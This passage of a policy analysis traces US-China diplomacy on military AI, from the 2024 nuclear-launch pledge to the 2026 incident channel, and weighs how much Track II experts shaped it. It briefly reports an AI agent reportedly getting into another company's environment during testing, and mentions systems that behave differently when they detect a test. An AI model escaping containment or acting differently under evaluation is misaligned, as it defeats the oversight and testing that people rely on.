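| US, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
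| Sullivan, June 2023 | Authorising the use of nuclear weapons |
| Hass and Kahl, April 2024 | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The 2022 and Seoul texts are broad, and the 2022 promise would cover warning systems because they help inform the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents' sentence and the experts' understanding cover only the decision itself. At first sight, this similarity looks like evidence that the experts' dialogue influenced the presidents' wording.

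But Deccan Herald reported that Sullivan had already asked for the narrower version in June 2023, ten months before the essay. He wanted a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. Any negotiator seeking Beijing's agreement would also have reduced the promise to its smallest useful form, and there are very few ways to word that.

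The match is weak evidence that the experts supplied the text. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a promise limited to the decision would be 80 per cent if they had supplied it and 70 per cent if they had played no part. Someone who started with even odds that they had supplied it would then raise that estimate only to about 53 per cent. The match would be much stronger if the presidents had repeated the experts' more distinctive idea, that humans must also "be responsible for" the decision, but they left it out.

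The next sentence of the Lima readout is a better example of matching words. In it, the presidents agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". According to Sandia, when China declined to join an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023, its delegation said that major powers should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to such technology. The phrase is vague, but Chinese diplomats had used it before and it was not particularly associated with the experts, so the Chinese government probably brought it to the negotiation.

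China's published papers explain less about the nuclear sentence. Sandia summarises four Chinese statements on AI governance from 2019 to 2024, which call for safe and controllable AI, a leading role for the United Nations and respect for each country's policies. In Sandia's account, none of them deals with nuclear launch. A Chinese official could have argued that "controllable" AI implied human control of nuclear weapons, but the papers had not committed Beijing to that position.

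### Why did Beijing agree in November?

Because the American government already held this view, the experts could have changed the result only by influencing China. China's record in the year before Lima does not suggest that they did so quickly. Beijing made no nuclear promise at Woodside, reportedly rejected one in Geneva in May and declined to sign the broader text in Seoul in September (Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). The last two refusals came after Hass and Kahl had reported that the Chinese experts agreed, so the experts' agreement evidently did not amount to Chinese policy.

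When a reporter in Lima asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He left the reporter to infer the rest and said only the Chinese could explain their decision (White House (2024)).

In January 2026 he wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and a month later he told Isaacson that it took "nearly a year". The longer figure puts the start before Woodside and the shorter one soon after it, but either way officials were working on the sentence before the April 2024 essay appeared. On 2 May 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to make the same pledge as the United States, Britain and France (GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*).

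Sullivan gives two reasons why Beijing was slow. Chinese officials distrust American proposals to reduce risk, and a separate deal with Washington would distance China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Expert dialogue might ease the distrust. For example, a Tsinghua scholar known to the foreign ministry could explain that the Americans were not using the promise to gain access to China's command facilities. But dialogue could not resolve the problem with Russia, because a meeting of Americans and Chinese cannot change Moscow's views.

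American officials had seen an opening for talks on nuclear weapons and AI that had little to do with experts. In June 2024 Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China did not want any discussion that might lead to limits on its growing nuclear arsenal but might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues, including AI (The Washington Times). A promise that humans would decide whether to launch would let Beijing show that it was a responsible nuclear power without discussing how many warheads it had. Scott Nover of GZERO Media likewise describes months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks before the agreement. The agreement's narrower text may also have helped, because unlike the Seoul document it did not cover warning systems.

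The timing may also help explain the statement. Lima was probably the last meeting between the two presidents, as Sullivan and reporters there acknowledged, and leaders often want something to announce on such occasions. Biden's team had two months left in office. Beijing could agree to the sentence without giving up much, and doing so might also help it with the next administration.

The agreement was less trivial than it sounds. In 2023 the United States removed a similar promise from its own declaration on military AI because, as the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins explained, it might become a "stumbling block" for other countries (Breaking Defense). If friendly governments hesitated over such a promise, it is not surprising that Beijing did too, or that overcoming its hesitation took a year of diplomacy.

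Even if experts helped to persuade Beijing, the Brookings–Tsinghua series might not deserve the credit. GCSP recorded that by December 2023 Chinese experts were also discussing AI in nuclear command in the Normandy talks. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported strong interest in AI at a preparatory meeting in summer 2024 for the next review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with calls for the five nuclear powers to take up the subject. A Chinese official who heard the same argument from several sources would have had trouble saying which one mattered.

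### How much credit the dialogue deserves

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue probably made it slightly easier for the two governments to start official talks on AI, by showing that Americans and Chinese could discuss the subject. But the talks did not depend on it. Both governments wanted a channel for their own reasons, leaders were paying more attention to AI in 2023, and Sullivan describes a proposal that he and his Chinese counterpart prepared. The evidence for a small contribution is the timing, the participants' access and their stated aims. It would be much stronger if an official from either government said that the experts' reports had influenced the decision. The dialogue deserves little credit or blame for what happened in Geneva, where the delegations followed other agendas.

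The experts are very unlikely to have given the presidents the idea for the nuclear statement, since the American government had published a stronger version in 2022. They may have helped Beijing accept the narrow version, for example by reassuring the foreign ministry about what it would and wouldn't cover. But nobody involved in the Chinese decision has offered evidence of this, China refused twice after the experts had agreed, and more than one unofficial channel was discussing the same subject. The evidence of influence is therefore weaker for the statement than for the talks, although participants have been prouder of the statement.

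Brookings describes the series as a place to explore issues before governments have fully developed their positions. That could describe China's position on nuclear launch, which was still open in 2023. The United States had already decided its position while Kahl was in the Pentagon.

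## Which of the experts' proposals have governments adopted?

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had taken up parts of three of the experts' proposals: a channel for AI incidents, an exchange about testing, and a promise of human control that goes beyond nuclear weapons. The channel has no published rules, and the testing exchange covers advanced AI models before their release, not weapons. The evidence for the wider promise is mostly one American cabinet member's remarks on television.

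### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official AI talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue on 19 May but gave no agenda. Its spokesman said only that he hoped AI would contribute to civilisation and the common welfare (Domino Theory, *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

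Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical talks instead of political ones.

On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). Greer said that export controls on chips were not part of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

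After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Wu reported that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though China's one-page statement gave few details.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them, and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree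 on human control of military SI* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a separate date for it (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Brookings scheduled an online discussion of the dialogue and the incident channel, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

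The table compares this record with the experts' main proposals. "Ignored" means that neither government seems to have taken up the proposal in a public statement, though officials may have discussed it in private.

| Proposal | Status | Closest official step |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Partly adopted | Agreement in principle, September 2026 |
| Human control beyond nuclear launch | Discussed | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
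| Exchange on testing | Partly adopted, but not for weapons | The US expects to compare practices for testing models before release |
| Common definitions | Ignored | None; the governments use different names for the dialogue |
| Protection of NC3 | Ignored | None |
| Notice of exercises | Ignored | A planned memorandum on military crises might include it |

### An incident channel without rules

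The incident channel is the closest match between an expert proposal and an official decision. Xiao had asked for one in May and again on 3 September, and Elmgren and Koh had published a design. Seventeen days after Xiao's second article, Bessent put his proposal to He Lifeng, and China accepted within the week.

The governments have not yet published answers to the questions the experts worked on most. According to EconoTimes, they have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what a government should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could misread a technical event as an attack. The experts had drafted possible answers. Elmgren and Koh proposed reporting only incidents that need an urgent large-scale response, and Qi had written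 a template for the message.

The channel might not cover a military accident. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's models, and the White House says the arrangement covers "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. If an American escort drone fired a missile at a Chinese coastguard cutter after mistaking it for a missile boat, the fault might lie in a small image-recognition program that few people would call superintelligent. The planned military memorandum could cover the missile, but Wu did not mention AI when describing it. An officer reporting the accident would have to choose between a channel for AI and one for the armed forces.

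### Did the experts or the Mythos model restart the talks?

Chinese experts asked for official talks before either government agreed to them. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for reviving the official AI dialogue, and at the Munich Security Conference in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks (aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

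On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release it to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in efforts to restart the talks. By 6 May the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the two governments were considering new talks. Chow reports that the model's capacity for cyberattacks concerned senior officials in both capitals.

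Mythos also gave the two governments different reasons to talk. Washington wanted to keep such abilities from hackers, the aim Bessent announced in May. Beijing had reason to worry about a capability that its own institutions could not examine. Anthropic let selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, use the model to strengthen their defences, but none of them was Chinese, and the company's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The Track II teams had already named hackers and terrorists as a shared danger in 2024, but officials who had just learned what Mythos could do had little need for a think tank's warning that criminals would want it.

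A July accident strengthened the case for an incident channel between the American and Chinese governments, which had no agreed way to discuss such an event. During testing, an agent from the American company OpenAI reportedly got into an environment run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

The experts may still have influenced the design of the channel, since officials who want one quickly tend to look for an existing plan. Like Elmgren and Koh's proposal, Bessent's covers AI incidents in general and uses civilian officials. It lacks the more distinctive features of their proposal, such as the threshold for reporting and the routine messages to keep the line working, so the resemblance is weak evidence that he borrowed from them.

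Experts also had access to the officials. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November at a dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues. The dinner shows that Bessent wanted these people to hear about his policy, but not that they had helped to write it.

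### What did the two presidents agree about humans?

According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways during one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version is far broader than the third, which covers only the start of major operations.

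| Case | "Any military decisions" | No "major military operation" without a human |
|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A president orders an air campaign and software chooses every target | Forbidden, unless someone reviews the targets | Allowed |
| An escort drone fires at a foreign fighter without asking | Forbidden | Probably allowed, since one shot is hardly a major operation |
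| An officer approves 500 strikes in three seconds each | Allowed | Allowed |

The second version is hard to apply to the air campaign because it leaves unclear whether choosing targets is part of the "action" or a detail of carrying it out. None of the versions defines "involved", so a person could be involved merely by switching the system on or by watching a screen while it fires. Kahl's pledge for peacetime encounters would require a person to authorise any use of weapons.

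China's wording is even vaguer. Xiao reports that Xi had already urged countries, in a July speech in Shanghai, to ensure that AI was "always under human control". That was advice to every country about AI in general, so China's use of the same phrase after Shenzhen does not confirm that Xi accepted a rule about weapons. Under the Chinese team's glossary, being able to supervise or stop a system counts as "human control", which would permit a munition that chooses which radar to attack as long as an operator can recall it.

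Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing. The 2024 statement did not arise from fear that either country was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024), so it was easy to keep. A rule about all military decisions could be much harder to keep, because both militaries are adopting software that ranks targets and suggests plans. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

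Little connects the promise to the experts' proposals. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had affirmed "appropriate human oversight or control" of AI weapons in 2020, but both governments had accepted human responsibility for autonomous weapons a year earlier. In November 2026 each government seems to have used its own existing language. Bessent had said on 10 November that the dialogue would deal with keeping human judgement in command of the technology, which is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and China used a phrase of Xi's.

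Sun wanted more countries to join the nuclear promise and wanted its details worked out. The Shenzhen understanding covers the same two countries and adds no detail. Of his proposals, it is closest to extending human control to other strategic systems, but it would cover nearly everything an army does as Bessent first described it.

### Testing without weapons and talks with two names

According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Kahl and the INHR–CNAS group had wanted militaries to compare how they test their own systems. The official plan adopts the idea of comparing tests but leaves out military systems. China's public summary does not list testing, so even the civilian exchange is still an American expectation.

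The two kinds of testing have different aims, but some methods could be used for both. A company might check whether a model will help a user break into a power station, while a navy needs to know whether its drone can recognise a fishing boat in fog. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing ways to test systems that behave differently when they detect a test (China Daily). An army that uses a language model to plan operations would also want such tests, since a model that was cautious in trials might recommend riskier attacks in a war.

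American policy explains the testing exchange about as well as the experts' proposals do. Bessent was already talking about best practices in May, and in June Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. MacCarthy and Schonander say the order gave Washington something to offer.

The governments have made less progress on definitions. In July the analyst Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China, predicted that the first meeting would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model (Quartz). The two governments now use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says the leaders preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as the term for the technologies covered. China's foreign ministry calls them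 the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes).

The difference in names could affect which incidents the two governments report through the incident channel. Suppose a fault in ordinary scheduling software closes twenty Chinese hospitals and spreads to hospitals abroad. An official in Beijing might report this as an AI incident under the Chinese name, but an official in Washington, going by the American name, could reasonably ask why the call had come to superintelligence specialists. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams dealt with this kind of problem by publishing their definitions side by side, and the governments could do the same without first agreeing on one term.

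### Why no action on NC3 or exercises?

The official agenda concentrates on dangers from outside the two governments, while protecting NC3 would mean limiting what the governments themselves may do. Before the September talks, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats (Stanciuc). Sharing this information could help both countries against criminals, but it would not stop either country's military hackers from using AI against the other's nuclear communications.

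One of Xiao's suggestions could connect the two subjects. Xiao proposed that the governments, as part of cooperation against non-state actors, identify protected kinds of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Either government would find it awkward to violate a list that both had published. Power grids and hospitals would be easier to list first than NC3, because officials could name them without revealing anything about their nuclear forces.

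Giving notice of exercises is mainly a matter for the armed forces, and accounts of the September talks mention no defence ministry. The planned military memorandum would be the natural place for it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level engagement and military dialogue suggested an effort to make stability more durable. But the memorandum could still leave exercises out, since its declared subject is what the two militaries do in a crisis.

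Governments have also made no visible progress on Kahl's proposed pledge not to use AI to fake official communications, although the new channel makes it more urgent. A false alert that seemed to come from the other government could cause the panic that the channel is meant to prevent. The officials who set up the channel will need some way to authenticate messages, and they could easily adopt the pledge at the same time.

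### Trade officials in charge

In 2024 a White House technology official and a foreign ministry diplomat led the talks in Geneva. In 2026 tariff negotiators lead them. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which was then in its eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xinhua's report that day mentioned AI in only one sentence, at the end of an account of economic talks (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

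This arrangement gives the AI dialogue some protection. China has suspended military contacts several times over political disputes, which is why Elmgren and Koh wanted a civilian host for the incident line. Trade negotiators also meet often, and a vice premier can bring a proposal close to Xi. China agreed to an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington, within a week of Bessent's proposal in New York, whereas agreement on the nuclear sentence of 2024 took about a year.

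Bessent does not command the Pentagon, and He Lifeng has no authority over the Central Military Commission, so neither can promise how a navy will use its drones. It is odd that the most detailed description of a presidential agreement about war came from a treasury secretary on a business channel. A defence secretary would have had to explain whether the agreement changed any existing rule, and officers would have known whether to act on it.

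The arrangement also ties AI to the schedule of trade talks. In September Trump and Xi extended their tariff truce by two months, and AsiaOne reported that the truce's future would probably depend on the Miami meeting. If it collapsed, the officials who would have to build the incident channel would also be fighting over tariffs.

The governments did follow the experts' advice to keep export controls out of the AI talks. Hass and Kahl had left them off their 2024 agenda, and MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended excluding them. But the Americans had already refused to bargain over chips in Geneva, so they needed little persuading. Xiao had also advised against new technology restrictions just before a meeting, but on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies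 rent in overseas data centres. The meeting went ahead, which suggests that such restrictions need not stop leaders from talking, though the new ones may have made Chinese officials less willing to put anything in writing.

### How much should the talks attempt?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to stay modest. In their plan, specialists from both governments would meet regularly and share how they find and reduce a few risks, including AI-assisted hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. Red lines might come later, after the exchanges had built some trust.

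They mainly argue that a country can adopt a good safety test whether or not its rival does. This avoids the problem Kahl raised, that nobody can verify limits on military software. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control as a framework for now. He said at the October Brookings event that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need (China Daily). He considers standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

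Other experts want commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues for agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the governments to draw red lines around subjects including AI-enabled cyber operations and "autonomous military escalation". The Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favors crisis communication and red lines for AI in nuclear command, provided that China does not simply fit into frameworks Washington has designed (aisafetychina).

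MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model for any understanding that comes out of the talks. They write that each country thought human control was wise for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of saying so. That account fits the United States better than China, which had declined to make the promise at least twice. Sullivan also remembers about a year of negotiation, which suggests that more than timing was in dispute.

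Their approach works best for promises that a government would keep even if its rival made none. An American president can keep software out of nuclear launch decisions without a Chinese promise to do the same. But a navy that gives notice of its drone swarm exercises while its rival stays silent gives away information and gets none in return. A pledge not to interfere with the other side's NC3 also has little value unless both sides make it. These proposals need a bargain, so a technical exchange that excludes bargaining would leave out the accidents between armed forces that the Track II teams spent years studying.

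The governments' public position is close to MacCarthy and Schonander's. Bessent presented the alert system as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. He did not commit to limiting advances in AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump told CBS in early November that he did not "mind guardrails" but did not want regulation to leave the United States far behind China. In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow the most advanced models.

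In two respects, though, the governments have gone further than MacCarthy and Schonander expected. In July the pair judged that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than the next phase could deliver, and asked only for a possible commitment to make contact when something urgent happened. By September the governments had agreed to set up a channel for that purpose, without the red lines. In November, if Bessent's account is right, the presidents also made a promise about war, which the modest plan had left out. Sheehan and Chan, who both favour starting small, had hoped the November round would produce a continuing structured dialogue and some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Military commitments would need a further step, bringing the two defence ministries into the talks.
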